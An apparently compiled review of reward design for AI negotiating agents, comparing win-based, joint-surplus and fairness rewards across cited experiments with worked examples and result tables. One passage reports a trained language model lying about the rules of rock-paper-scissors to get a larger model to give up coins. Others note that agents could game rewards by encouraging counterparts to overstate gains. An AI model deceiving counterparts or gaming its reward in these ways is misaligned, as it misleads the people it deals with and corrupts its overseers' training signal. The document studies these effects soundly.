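Suppose two agents each win 30 of 100 games, with an average gain of 40 per win. The first refuses to trade in its other 70 games, which end as draws with no gain. The second accepts trades in those games that gain it 30 each but leave it slightly behind the other side. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the first agent has an average reward of 0.30 and an average gain of 12, while the second has an average reward of −0.40 and an average gain of 33. Training on this reward would favour the first agent, although the second earns its owner almost three times as much.

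Published win rates are just as ambiguous. DEPT's agent won 32.4% of its Negotiation games, but the paper does not separate losses from draws in the rest. In *SPIRAL*, the self-play win rates of the first and second players add up to 100% at every stage, so either draws almost never happened or the rates exclude them.

A sample conversation in *Breaking the Impasse* suggests that an agent's win rate can also rise despite poor arithmetic. The opponent offers 3 wood for 2 ore. The trained agent values wood at 12 per unit and ore at 40, so it would give up 80 in value for 36, a loss of 44. It calculates both totals correctly but concludes that the trade will increase the value of its resources, and accepts. The paper nevertheless presents this as an example of effective reasoning.

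### Reasoning as the purpose of the training

The defence of this kind of training is that it is meant to improve the model's reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues call competitive pressure a "training scaffold" and contrast their work with systems built to win a particular game. On this view, the model need not reach good deals, as long as practice in planning and calculation helps it on other tasks.

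There is evidence for that benefit. Training on all three games raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, and training on Negotiation alone raised it to 40.0%. In *GAMESMITH*, a model of the same size improved from 45.5% to 64.9% on the paper's 13 tests. Most of that gain came from imitating a larger model, which raised the score to 62.5%. Imitating the same model on reasoning data without games raised it to 60.8%, so the games added fairly little.

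These results do not show that the reward has to be relative, because none of the comparisons tests the same negotiation scored by who wins and by each player's own gain. A program can compute an own-share reward just as easily, and the players would still have to infer each other's values and plan their trades. An own-share reward might therefore improve reasoning equally well without penalising deals that help both sides.

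The defence also fits some of the work less well than the rest. Wang and colleagues want to build social agents, and they expect the skills learned in Negotiation to help with allocating resources and coordinating with others whose interests partly overlap, so it matters whether the agent can reach a deal that benefits both sides.

The papers test their models on unfamiliar versions of the bargaining games. The SPIRAL model trained on all three games won 33.2% of its matches in the original Negotiation and 31.0% with eight resources. For the 4-billion-parameter DEPT model, the win rate fell from 32.4% to 15.4% when the resource values changed at random and the game lasted six turns instead of ten. Ore is always worth more than wheat in the original game, so the DEPT model may have relied partly on that fixed ranking. Its win rate fell less, from 34.1% to 30.5%, in a shorter version of Two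 Dollar with pools of $2 to $20.

All of these tests still count wins. None of them checks whether a win-trained model refuses profitable deals in a negotiation where it is scored on its own payoff. This work therefore provides no direct evidence on whether the habits carry over to other bargaining.

Testing this would require a comparison with agents trained on their own payoff, because those agents can become greedy too. Piche and colleagues trained language models this way in repeated games. In one of the games, two players claim hats, books and balls, and if the claims exceed the supply, the program divides the items in proportion to the claims. When one player claims all of ten balls and the other claims five, they receive 6.7 and 3.3. The models learned to make greedy claims, and across the study, agents trained this way could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model. Greed could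 not cause a breakdown in the claiming game because the rules always produce a division. The comparison would have to use a game in which either side can walk away to detect the effect of win scoring.

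## Rewarding the joint surplus

A joint-surplus reward gives each agent in a negotiation the sum of both agents' payoffs. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so both have a reason to reach a deal and to look for the one with the highest total. When they divide items, the total is highest if each item goes to the agent that values it more. To find that division, at least one agent must know both sets of values, so an agent gains by revealing its own.

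The sum of the two agents' scores does not show how the points are split between them. Suppose Alice and Bob divide a hat, a ball and a book, which are worth 5, 4 and 1 points to Alice and 4, 5 and 1 to Bob. The sum is the same whichever of them gets the book.

| Alice takes | Bob takes | Alice's points | Bob's points | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and book | Ball | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Hat | Ball and book | 5 | 6 | 11 |
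| Everything | Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ball and book | Hat | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If Alice takes everything, both agents still earn 91% of the highest possible reward. They should prefer that deal to the 5–4 split in the last row, which gives the hat and the ball each to the agent who values it less. If Bob valued every item slightly less than Alice does, giving her everything would earn both agents the highest possible reward.

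In price haggling, the buyer's and seller's payoffs add up to the same total at every price, so an agent trained with GRPO to maximize that total would learn to close deals and then stop improving. It would not learn to avoid prices above the buyer's limit, because the seller gains whatever the buyer loses. The reward still discourages deals when no surplus exists, since the total is then negative.

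### The founding experiment

In 2018 Cao and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with at most five of each. Each agent had a private value for each type of item, from 0 to 10 per unit. The agents took turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. Both got nothing if they ran out of turns or if the accepted proposal asked for more items than were available. A fixed limit of ten turns favoured the agent with the last proposal, so in the main experiments the limit varied at random between 4 and 10.

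During training, agents in selfish pairs were rewarded for their own share, and agents in prosocial pairs for the joint surplus. Depending on the condition, agents could see each other's proposals, exchange messages, do both or do neither. A message was a string of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11. The symbols had no meaning at the start of training, and the messages were not binding. When proposals were hidden, each agent still chose a division, which its partner could accept without seeing it.

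| Communication | Selfish, random limit | Prosocial, random limit | Selfish, ten turns | Prosocial, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 (3.0) | 0.95 (2.3) | 0.23 (7.9) | 0.85 (3.3) |
| Messages | 0.75 (5.4) | 0.99 (3.7) | 0.74 (4.3) | 0.95 (4.6) |
| Proposals | 0.81–0.95 | 0.93 (3.1) | 0.76 (10.0) | 0.96 (9.1) |
| Both | 0.87 (3.4) | 0.92 (3.0) | 0.76 (10.0) | 0.96 (9.1) |

*Average share of the highest possible joint reward, with the average number of turns in brackets. The range for selfish pairs with proposals covers the middle half of results.*

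With messages alone, prosocial pairs reached 99% of the best possible total and selfish pairs reached 75%. Most of this 24-point gap comes from the reward rather than the messages, because the gap was already 18 points when the agents could not communicate.

Prosocial pairs could do well without communicating because an agent's own values are a good guide to who should get what. On average, a unit is worth 5 points to a given agent and 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. If one agent always takes everything, the pair therefore gets about 73% of the best possible total. If that agent keeps only the item types it values above 5 and leaves the rest to its partner, the pair gets about 93%. The silent prosocial pairs reached 95% in 2.3 turns on average, so the second agent must usually have accepted the first proposal without seeing it.

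The selfish pairs' 75% is close to the result when one agent takes everything, which is roughly what happened with messages alone. One agent or the other took all the items, in no fixed pattern. When the agents could see each other's proposals, they negotiated better, and each got more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. On a scale where 1 means getting everything an agent values, the first agent's final payoff was 0.24 below the value of its opening proposal, and the second agent's was 0.18 below. Agents trained on an own-share reward can therefore learn to compromise if their offers are visible and binding.

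Under the random limit, adding visible proposals to messages lowered the prosocial pairs' score from 0.99 to 0.92. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents got stuck relying on proposals, which have a clear meaning from the start, before they had learned to use the symbols. With ten guaranteed turns, prosocial pairs that could see proposals scored 0.96 and used nine turns on average. They seem to have used early proposals to signal their values, and the reward did not penalize them for taking more turns.

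### What the messages meant

To find out what the messages contained, the researchers trained separate networks to predict the agents' private values from them. For prosocial pairs, the predictions were right for 81% of the second agent's values but only 26% of the first agent's, compared with 20% by chance. The second agent had learned to describe its values, and the first had learned to choose a division using both agents' values. For selfish pairs, the predictions were barely better than chance, and most of the messages repeated a single symbol.

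In one prosocial game, the pool was four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued them at 1, 7 and 9 points each, and the second at 7, 0 and 10. The first agent initially planned to keep the cherries and the strawberry, for a joint total of 72. A message from its partner led it to give up the strawberry, which raised the total by only one point, to the maximum of 73.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of such experiments, explains why the reward affects how agents communicate. When agents share a reward, communication can only help them. When their interests diverge, a sender may gain by misleading the receiver, so the receiver has less reason to pay attention to its messages.

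Cao and colleagues' conclusion that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge now looks too strong. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) found that partly competing agents can learn to communicate with standard training methods, and communicate more when their interests overlap more. Their game, with one sender and one receiver, was simpler than a negotiation.

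### Selfish and prosocial agents in one community

In their third experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent against a community of ten, of which either one or five were prosocial and the rest selfish. The agent met one member at a time, and both learned from each meeting. In half the settings, the agent could tell which member it was facing. The researchers then tested it against only the prosocial members. The table shows how much a selfish agent got, as a share of what the whole pool was worth to it.

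| Selfish agent's position | Prosocial members | Proposals: unidentified → identified | Messages: unidentified → identified | Both: unidentified → identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves first | 1 | 0.81 → 0.96 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.87 → 0.97 |
| Moves first | 5 | 0.82 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 1.00 |
| Moves second | 1 | 0.76 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.76 → 1.00 |
| Moves second | 5 | 0.88 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 1.00 |

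A selfish agent that could identify its partners took 95% to 100% of its own maximum from the prosocial ones. At 100%, the selfish agent gets every item it values, and its partner gets only items that are worthless to the selfish agent. When messages were the only channel of communication, the selfish agent did almost as well without being able to identify its partners. A likely reason is that its partners were accepting divisions they could not see.

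The prosocial members had trained only against this selfish agent, so they had plenty of chances to learn to resist it. But resisting would not have raised their reward, since even a deal that gives the selfish agent everything earns a prosocial agent far more than no deal.

When the fixed agent was also prosocial, the pairs reached 90% to 98% of the best total, and identification made no consistent difference. Only one of these communities developed a language that clearly improved its deals. Even in that community, members used the symbols differently from one another when talking to the same agent, so a prosocial agent may have trouble understanding a partner it did not train with.

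### Language models trained on total payoffs

Language models start with a shared language, so they do not have to invent one. When Liao and colleagues trained a model on joint surplus in 2024, its conversations with itself grew longer, and it often stated its exact values. Conversations under the own-share reward became shorter.

| Games that end in a Pareto-optimal deal | Before training | After training |
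|---|---|---|
| Own share, self-play | 2.2% | 46.0% |
| Joint surplus, self-play | 5.8% | 89.6% |
| Own share, with people | 8.9% | 49.0% |
| Joint surplus, with people | 16.3% | 38.0% |

When playing against itself, the model trained on the joint reward reached a deal in 91% of games, and nearly all of its deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with about half under the own-share reward. The difference in total points was smaller. Dividing the average scores by the agreement rates gives about 13.3 points per deal for the joint reward and 12.0 for own share, out of a possible 15. A deal can be Pareto-optimal without having the highest total, as when Alice takes everything in the opening example.

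With people, the joint-reward model reached fewer deals than the own-share model, and a smaller share of its games ended in a Pareto-optimal deal. Some people did not read its long messages in full and then submitted proposals that did not match. So even a reward that removes every strategic reason for talks to fail can lead to more failures if it encourages a style of conversation that people find hard to follow.

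In 2025, Piche and colleagues compared the two rewards in a game designed to make honesty valuable. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. A hidden draw of rock, paper or scissors determines which player values each coin at 10 points and which at 1. Each player sees only its own hand and sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same time. If they claim more coins than there are, the coins are split in proportion to their claims, as in the researchers' item-division game.

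The highest possible total is 100 points per round, or an average of 50 for each player. Prosocial pairs, trained on the sum of both players' payoffs, averaged 49.9 each. Pairs trained on their own payoffs learned to claim all the coins every time and averaged 27.5. The prosocial players also scored equally, but only because the game gives each player the better hand equally often.

When a prosocial agent met a selfish one, it averaged 17.5 points and the selfish agent 50.6. Trusting the other side lowered its score by 10 points a round compared with what two selfish agents earn from each other. A player that claimed all the coins when it had the better hand and none when it had the worse one would still average 25 against an opponent that always claims everything. The prosocial agent's lower score suggests that it sometimes gave up coins it valued highly, perhaps because it believed a false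 message.

False messages do not fully explain this weakness, because it also appears when both sides' values are public. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested small networks in an item-division game of this kind. Agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other, but they did not learn to retaliate against selfish agents, which exploited them.

Advantage Alignment, the method introduced in that paper and adapted to language models by Piche and colleagues, weights the other side's results according to how the game has gone for the agent. It takes a move's usual advantage, which is how much better the move turned out than average, and adds the other side's advantage multiplied by a running total of the agent's own past advantages. The running total acts like a prosocial weight that can change sign, so training encourages moves that help the other side when the agent has been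 doing well and moves that hurt the other side when the agent has been doing badly.

Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other, less than the prosocial pairs but well above the selfish ones. Against selfish agents, they earned 26.2 points and their opponents earned 30.0, so they were much harder to exploit. However, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. The method depends on repeated rounds, because an agent that meets each buyer only once has no past behaviour to respond to.

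### A shared score from an AI judge

Many disagreements have no payoffs to add up. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,100 dilemmas, such as whether a therapist should report a client's confession when an innocent person is in prison for the crime. The model negotiated with a frozen copy of itself, and the two had opposing goals, such as keeping costs low or quality high. A second language model decided whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. If they agreed within seven turns, it scored the plan from 0 to 5; otherwise the score was zero.

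The score was a single rating of the final plan on "Collective Agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. It resembles a joint-surplus reward in that it had no separate term for either negotiator, but it was not calculated by adding up how well the plan served each side.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 92% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed to agree fell from 2.3 to 1.9. On separate test dilemmas, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%. The best plans already scored close to 5 at the start, so training mainly made poor plans rarer. When another model compared the trained model's resolutions with the original model's, it chose the trained model's 57% to 63% of the time.

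Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They instructed the judge not to count an unwilling surrender as agreement, but they did not measure how well the final plans met each side's goal. One copy could therefore have learned to give in early in a way the judge accepted. The experiments also did not separate the effect of negotiating from that of practising on dilemmas.

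### Relying on the other side's stated values

A simulator can compute the joint surplus exactly, as it could for contract negotiations like those of Tabacof and Joglekar. In a real negotiation, the trained agent must still judge who values each item most, and it knows the other side's values only from what that side says.

A selfish counterpart has an incentive to exaggerate its values. Suppose Alice gives each item to whoever reports the higher value for it. Bob could claim that everything is worth 20 points to him and take the whole pool. Requiring each side's values to add up to 10 limits the exaggeration but does not prevent it. If Alice honestly reveals that the hat is worth 5 to her, the ball 4 and the book 1, Bob can then report 5.5, 4.5 and 0. He gets the hat and the ball, whose true value to him is 9 points, and Alice gets 1 point for the book. With honest reports, he would have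 received 5 or 6 points. The true total falls from 11 to 10, but the reported total is still 11, so Alice sees no sign that Bob misreported his values.

Trained language models do learn to make such claims. The selfish agent that Piche and colleagues trained against GPT-OSS-120B in the coin game sometimes misstated the rules of rock, paper, scissors. When it held scissors against rock, for example, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. The larger model, running with low reasoning effort, accepted these claims.

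A different formula for dividing the surplus would not solve the problem. The forum post *Lying in negotiations* argues that every bargaining rule that depends only on the two sides' utilities and the disagreement point is "maximally vulnerable to lying". The outcome may be less one-sided if both sides misreport. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studied two people who choose what utilities to report before a bargaining rule divides several goods between them. For a class of well-known rules, one equilibrium is close to what they would reach by trading at market prices with equal budgets. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) proved a similar result for a rule that puts everyone's utilities on a common scale and maximises their sum. Sobel's results assume that everyone reports strategically, but an agent trained on joint surplus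 with copies of itself has learned to be honest.

Training against counterparts that exaggerate could help, because the simulator would still score each deal by the true values. The agent would then score higher by discounting claims that lower the real total, such as Bob's claim to the hat. It would gain nothing by keeping the book for itself, since the book is worth the same to both of them.

This problem is worse if developers continue training on real negotiations, because exaggerated claims then distort the reward. If a buyer whose real limit is $50 claims a limit of $60, the recorded surplus rises by $10 although the deal is no better. An agent could raise its reward by encouraging counterparts to overstate how much they gained.

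Liao and colleagues expect that training on real tasks will have to rely on learned evaluators instead of exact scores. Anantaprayoon and colleagues used such an evaluator as their judge. On a sample of 100 negotiations that ended in agreement, it gave the same score as a stronger model only 28% of the time, and the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.24.

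## Adding a fairness term to the reward

A joint-surplus reward does not depend on who gets the gains, so a selfish counterpart can take almost all of them from an agent trained on it. A fairness term makes the agent's reward depend on how the two sides divide the gains. Most researchers have used the inequity-aversion formula, in which α sets the penalty for getting less than the other side and β the penalty for getting more.

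### Inequity aversion in games with many steps

Fehr and Schmidt designed their formula for games that end with a single payoff to each player. In a video game, players earn points at different moments, so even two agents that take turns would look unequal at any given step. Hughes and colleagues solved this by comparing running totals that fade over time. Agent i's running total at step t is

e_i(t) = γλ·e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t),

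where r_i is the reward the agent has just earned and γλ, the product of a discount factor and a smoothing parameter, is below 1. With N agents, the reward used in training is

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0).

Each sum runs over the other agents, and every agent can see all the running totals.

Suppose γλ is 0.95 and two agents alternate in eating apples worth 1 point each. The first apple puts one agent ahead by 1. At the next step, that agent's total decays to 0.95 and the other agent eats an apple, so the gap shrinks to 0.05. If the agents compared only their latest rewards, the gap would be 1 point at both steps.

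Smoothing also changes the effect of the weights. An agent that eats one apple more than everyone else pays a penalty at every step until its lead fades. With γλ at 0.95, these penalties add up to 20β, so a β of 0.05 cancels the value of the apple. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a single negotiation, a β of 0.05 would barely affect the agent's demands, while an α of 5 would make it refuse any final offer below 45% of the surplus. A designer therefore can't copy weights from one kind of game to the other.

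The researchers tested the formula on groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and never grow back in an area where the agents have picked every apple. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

In Cleanup, groups with the penalty for being ahead learned a pattern in which two agents cleaned regularly, and the total score rose. Cleaning reduces an agent's lead because it grows apples for the others to eat. The penalty for being behind did not help in Cleanup, but it produced the larger improvement of the two penalties in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others for taking too many apples, and the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines.

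Both penalties helped by giving agents early feedback. A selfish agent has trouble learning that eating apples now can leave the orchard bare hundreds of steps later, whereas the penalty arrives almost at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

These results are weak evidence about two-party bargaining. Negotiators usually receive their reward only once, at the end, so an early warning matters less. Punishment in Harvest also does far more damage for what the punisher gives up. An agent there gives up 1 point to remove 50 from its target, while when a negotiator refuses 2 coins out of 10, the other side loses only 4 coins for each coin the negotiator gives up. Agents can eat apples without each other's consent, so the games have no equivalent of failing to reach a deal. The agents can also see who is ahead, which negotiators with private values can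 only guess.

The same paper includes small two-player games that are closer to bargaining. In one, an agent could send all its uneaten apples to the other player. Agents with the penalty for being ahead gave their apples away more often than selfish agents did, although this could only lower their own score. In another game, agents with the penalty for being behind destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing by it. The first choice resembles a generous offer and the second resembles a refusal, but neither required an agreement.

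Hughes and colleagues also warn that agents with only the penalty for being ahead are "quite exploitable". In Cleanup, this penalty worked only when a large part of the group had it. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) later removed the need to set the weights by hand. A small network turned the players' recent or expected rewards into an extra reward, and an evolutionary search kept the networks that led to high scores.

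### Target ratios and combined rewards

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person weighs other people's outcomes against their own. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. If x is the agent's payoff and y is the average payoff of the others, the angle is

θ = arctan(y/x).

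The angle θ is 0° when the agent takes everything, 45° when payoffs are equal and 90° when the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward is x − k·|target − θ|, where x is its own payoff and k sets the strength of the penalty. Alice's deal at 8 to 0 has an angle of 0°, and the deal she missed, at 8 to 7, has an angle of 41°. With a target of 45°, she would have received almost no penalty for the missed deal. The formula doesn't work for failed talks, because the angle is undefined when both payoffs are zero.

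McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest.

| Target angle | Harvest: total score | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total score | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° (equal) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

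*Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.*

Agents with the 45° target shared more equally than selfish agents but earned little more in Harvest and almost nothing in Cleanup. The researchers had set the penalty's strength using trial runs with altruistic agents, so another value might have suited the 45° agents better. The altruistic populations earned high totals, but a few agents collected most of the reward while the rest worked for them.

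*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes a later version that projects the payoffs onto the target direction instead of penalising the distance from it. The projection is x·cos θ + y·sin θ. At 45° this equals about 0.71(x + y), which is a joint-surplus reward. At that angle, the later version therefore rewards only the total, regardless of how it is split, whereas the earlier version favours an even split.

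Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, combine efficiency and equality in a single ratio. The reward is the group's average payoff divided by the sum of a small constant and the agent's relative distance from that average. They prove that the best policies under this reward divide a shared resource equally and leave none of it unused, if agents can divide it over unlimited time. Items in a single negotiation are harder to divide. If the constant is 0.1, a deal at 7 to 7 scores 70 and one at 9 to 8 scores about 54, so the agent would choose the first deal even though the second gives both sides more. An inequity-averse agent with β = 0.75 would take the 9 points, which are worth 8.25 to it after the penalty.

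Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for the other side with concern for equality:

u = (s·x^ρ + (1 − s)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here s is the weight on the agent's own payoff. When ρ is 1, the reward is a weighted sum, and lower values of ρ give more influence to whichever payoff is smaller. When s and ρ are both 0.5, Alice's 8–0 deal scores 2 and the 8–7 deal scores 7.5. The researchers applied the formula to expected future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues had used past rewards.

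They trained pairs of agents ten times with each reward on a version of Cleanup in which half of all attempts to clean fail.

| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Joint points per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

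When the agents shared the average reward, which is equivalent to joint surplus, one did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. Inequity aversion hardly raised the total, but it made the scores more equal, mainly because the agent that did not clean left some apples for the other. In Harvest, where the comparison used only one random seed, inequity-averse pairs had the lowest total of the four.

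The combined reward succeeded by making the agents very generous. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set s to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2, so each agent valued the other's payoff more than its own. An agent with those weights, dividing ten coins with another agent, would maximize its reward by keeping about 2.6. Such generosity may help two agents maintain a shared orchard, but few owners would want it from a negotiator.

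### Fair and selfish agents in negotiations with people

The main evidence on bargaining comes from Chawla and colleagues, who trained small networks on Deal or No Deal in 2023. They compared rewarding the agent for its own points with rewarding it by the inequity-aversion formula, with α and β both at 0.75. They also trained agents against three different partners: a model that imitated people, and a selfish agent and a fair agent that had each already trained against that model.

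Combining the two rewards with the three partners produced six agents. All started from the imitation model and practised in about 16,000 negotiations against a partner that did not learn. Each agent then negotiated with 90 to 103 people, and nobody took part twice.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points | Walkaways | Agent's points per deal | Messages |
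|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% | 6.32 | 4.4 |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% | 6.43 | 4.7 |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% | 6.12 | 4.9 |
| Selfish | Imitation | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% | 6.96 | 8.7 |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% | 6.88 | 6.5 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% | 6.54 | 6.3 |

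*Walkaways are talks that ended without a deal. They count as zero in all the points columns except points per deal.*

The selfish agents earned more in the deals they closed, averaging 6.79 points compared with 6.28 for the fair agents. They also failed to reach a deal more often, and over all conversations the agents' points did not differ significantly. The fairness term therefore did not measurably reduce the owner's points, but the test could easily have missed a small reduction because the standard error of each agent's average was 0.3 to 0.4 points.

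People averaged 5.73 points against the fair agents and 5.16 against the selfish ones. They were also more satisfied with the outcome when they faced the fair agents, and liked those agents more. The agents' performance did not differ significantly between people classed by a personality test as mainly prosocial and those classed as mainly self-interested.

The training partner mattered only for the selfish agents. Fair agents failed to reach a deal in 5% to 6% of talks whichever partner they had trained with. Selfish agents failed in about 20% to 24% of talks after training with the imitation model or the fair partner, but in under 10% after training with the selfish partner. Chawla and colleagues explain that an uncompromising partner produces many failed talks in training, so the agent learns that refusing to compromise can leave it with nothing.

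The selfish agent with a selfish partner also had the highest joint total, at 12.09. Its lead over the best fair agent, at 11.91, is well within the margin of error. The selfish agent's deals averaged 13.4 joint points and the fair agent's 12.7, but the fair agent closed more deals.

#### Quick agreement by the fair agents

The fair agents' shorter conversations suggest that they agreed quickly, sometimes too quickly to find the better trades. One conversation was over three books, a hat and two balls. Each book was worth 2 points to the fair agent, the hat 2 and each ball 1. The person valued the hat at 8, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. The person offered the agent both balls and one book, and the agent immediately accepted. The person scored 8 and the agent 4, but the agent's reward was only 1 because it was four points behind.

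The person had kept two books that were worthless to them. If the agent had asked for them, the score could have been 8 to 8, for a fairness reward of 8. So the formula did not favour this deal over a request for more. The agent may have learned that an early "deal" usually leads to an acceptable result.

#### Agents against other agents

Chawla and colleagues also ran 388 conversations between each pair of agents. The two selfish agents that had seen few failures in training tended to exploit the fair agents. When they met similarly selfish agents, both sides held out for more, many talks reached the 20-message limit, and average scores were extremely low. The selfish agent with a selfish training partner consistently scored well and allowed its counterparts to score well too.

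In theory, an α of 0.75 should protect a fair agent from the worst offers. But a wide range of poor deals, such as the one at 4 to 8, still give it a higher reward than no deal.

#### The researchers' conclusion and its limits

Chawla and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn to compromise without a fairness term if its training partner is tough enough. They compare this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because a selfish agent also creates value for the other side. Their results support the claim that the training partner matters, but they don't show that the selfish agent is better overall than the fair ones, and people preferred dealing with the fair agents.

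The design separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the partner. With the imitation model as the partner, changing the reward from selfish to fair cut walkaways from 19.8% to 5.2%. Keeping the selfish reward but changing the partner to the selfish agent cut them from 19.8% to 9.7%.

The effects of α and β cannot be separated, because both weights were 0.75 in every fair agent. β should reduce breakdowns by lowering the agent's demands, while α should increase them by making the agent refuse poor offers. The low failure rates suggest that β had the larger effect with these human partners, but confirming this would require testing agents with only one of the penalties.

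The experiment also can't show that equality itself was responsible. In the ten-coin example, a prosocial weight of 0.5 or a penalty of 5 coins for no deal lowers the best demand to 5 coins, just as the fairness term does, but Chawla and colleagues tested neither. They also trained only one agent for each combination of reward and partner, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

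Their failure rates also can't be compared with those from 2017. In nearly 30% of conversations, the agent and the person entered different final deals. The researchers usually traced this to a mistake, worked out by hand what the two had agreed, and counted the conversation as a deal, whereas Lewis and colleagues had scored conflicting entries as zero.

### Different definitions of an equal deal

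In another conversation, a person offered a selfish agent the only book and asked for the hat and four balls, "to make sure we both get 5". The person valued the book at 5 points and the hat and balls at 5 in total. But the agent valued the book at 8, so the deal would have given it 8 points and the person 5. The agent kept asking for the hat as well, and the person walked away.

A designer has to decide what the fairness term should compare. It could use the two sides' points, their shares of the best outcome each could get, or their gains over no deal. In Deal or No Deal these definitions agree, because the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player and no deal is worth zero. In most real negotiations, the fairest deal can depend on the definition.

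Suppose companies A and B negotiate how to split 12 hours a week on a shared machine. Each hour is worth $100 to A and $200 to B. If the talks fail, A gets nothing, while B can earn $900 on another machine.

| Definition of equality | Hours for A and B | Payoffs | Shares of each side's best outcome | Gains over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal points (dollars) | 8 and 4 | $800 and $800 | 67% and 33% | $800 and −$100 |
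| Equal shares of the best outcome | 6 and 6 | $600 and $1,200 | 50% and 50% | $600 and $300 |
| Equal gains over no deal | 5 and 7 | $500 and $1,400 | 42% and 58% | $500 and $500 |

B would refuse the deal with equal dollar payoffs because it can earn $900 without A, so an agent for A that insisted on this kind of equality would cause a breakdown. A joint-surplus agent would choose none of these deals and would give B all 12 hours.

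The definition of fairness can also reverse the agent's behaviour. An agent for A with α = β = 0.75 would value the six-hour split differently under each definition. If the reward compares dollars, A is $600 behind, so the deal is worth 600 − 0.75 × 600 = $150 to the agent, which should push for more hours. If the reward compares gains over no deal, A is $300 ahead, so the deal is worth 600 − 0.75 × 300 = $375, and giving B another hour raises the agent's reward to $500. If the reward compares shares of the best outcome, there is no penalty.

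The value of β above which an agent should give things away changes too. When both sides value a coin equally, an agent that is ahead gains by giving coins away only if β is above 0.5. An hour costs A $100 but is worth $200 to B, so giving B an hour closes the gap by $300. An agent that compares gains should therefore give hours away if β is above one third.

Fairness could also be defined as envy-freeness, which means that neither side would prefer the other's share to its own. Each side judges both shares by its own values, so there is no need to compare A's dollars with B's. Since the hours are identical, the only envy-free division of all 12 is six each.

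A designer can also maximise the Nash product, which is the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. For the machine, this product is highest when A gets 3.75 hours, so that A gains $375 and B gains $750. The choice stays the same if one company counts in cents or euros, whereas comparing raw points or gains would depend on the units.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) uses the Nash product to assess language models in 160 trading tasks. It measures each side's gain as a fraction of the surplus, so the product cannot exceed 0.25, and it treats deals scoring at least 0.20 as both fair and efficient. This threshold is lenient, since any split between about 28–72 and 72–28 meets it in price haggling. The models reached agreement easily but still had trouble reaching deals that were both valuable and fair.

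### Fairness training for language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for unequal payoffs in a bargaining or ultimatum game. Recent work on negotiation mostly rewards the agent's own payoff, as Tabacof and Joglekar did. A few studies use related fairness or moral rewards.

#### A fair deal as a reference point

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six negotiation and scheduling tasks to correct the tendency of helpful assistants to give way at the first sign of resistance. For Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, they computed the best result an agent can get from a deal that is Pareto-optimal and envy-free. For job interviews, they used the deal that makes the worse-off side as well off as possible.

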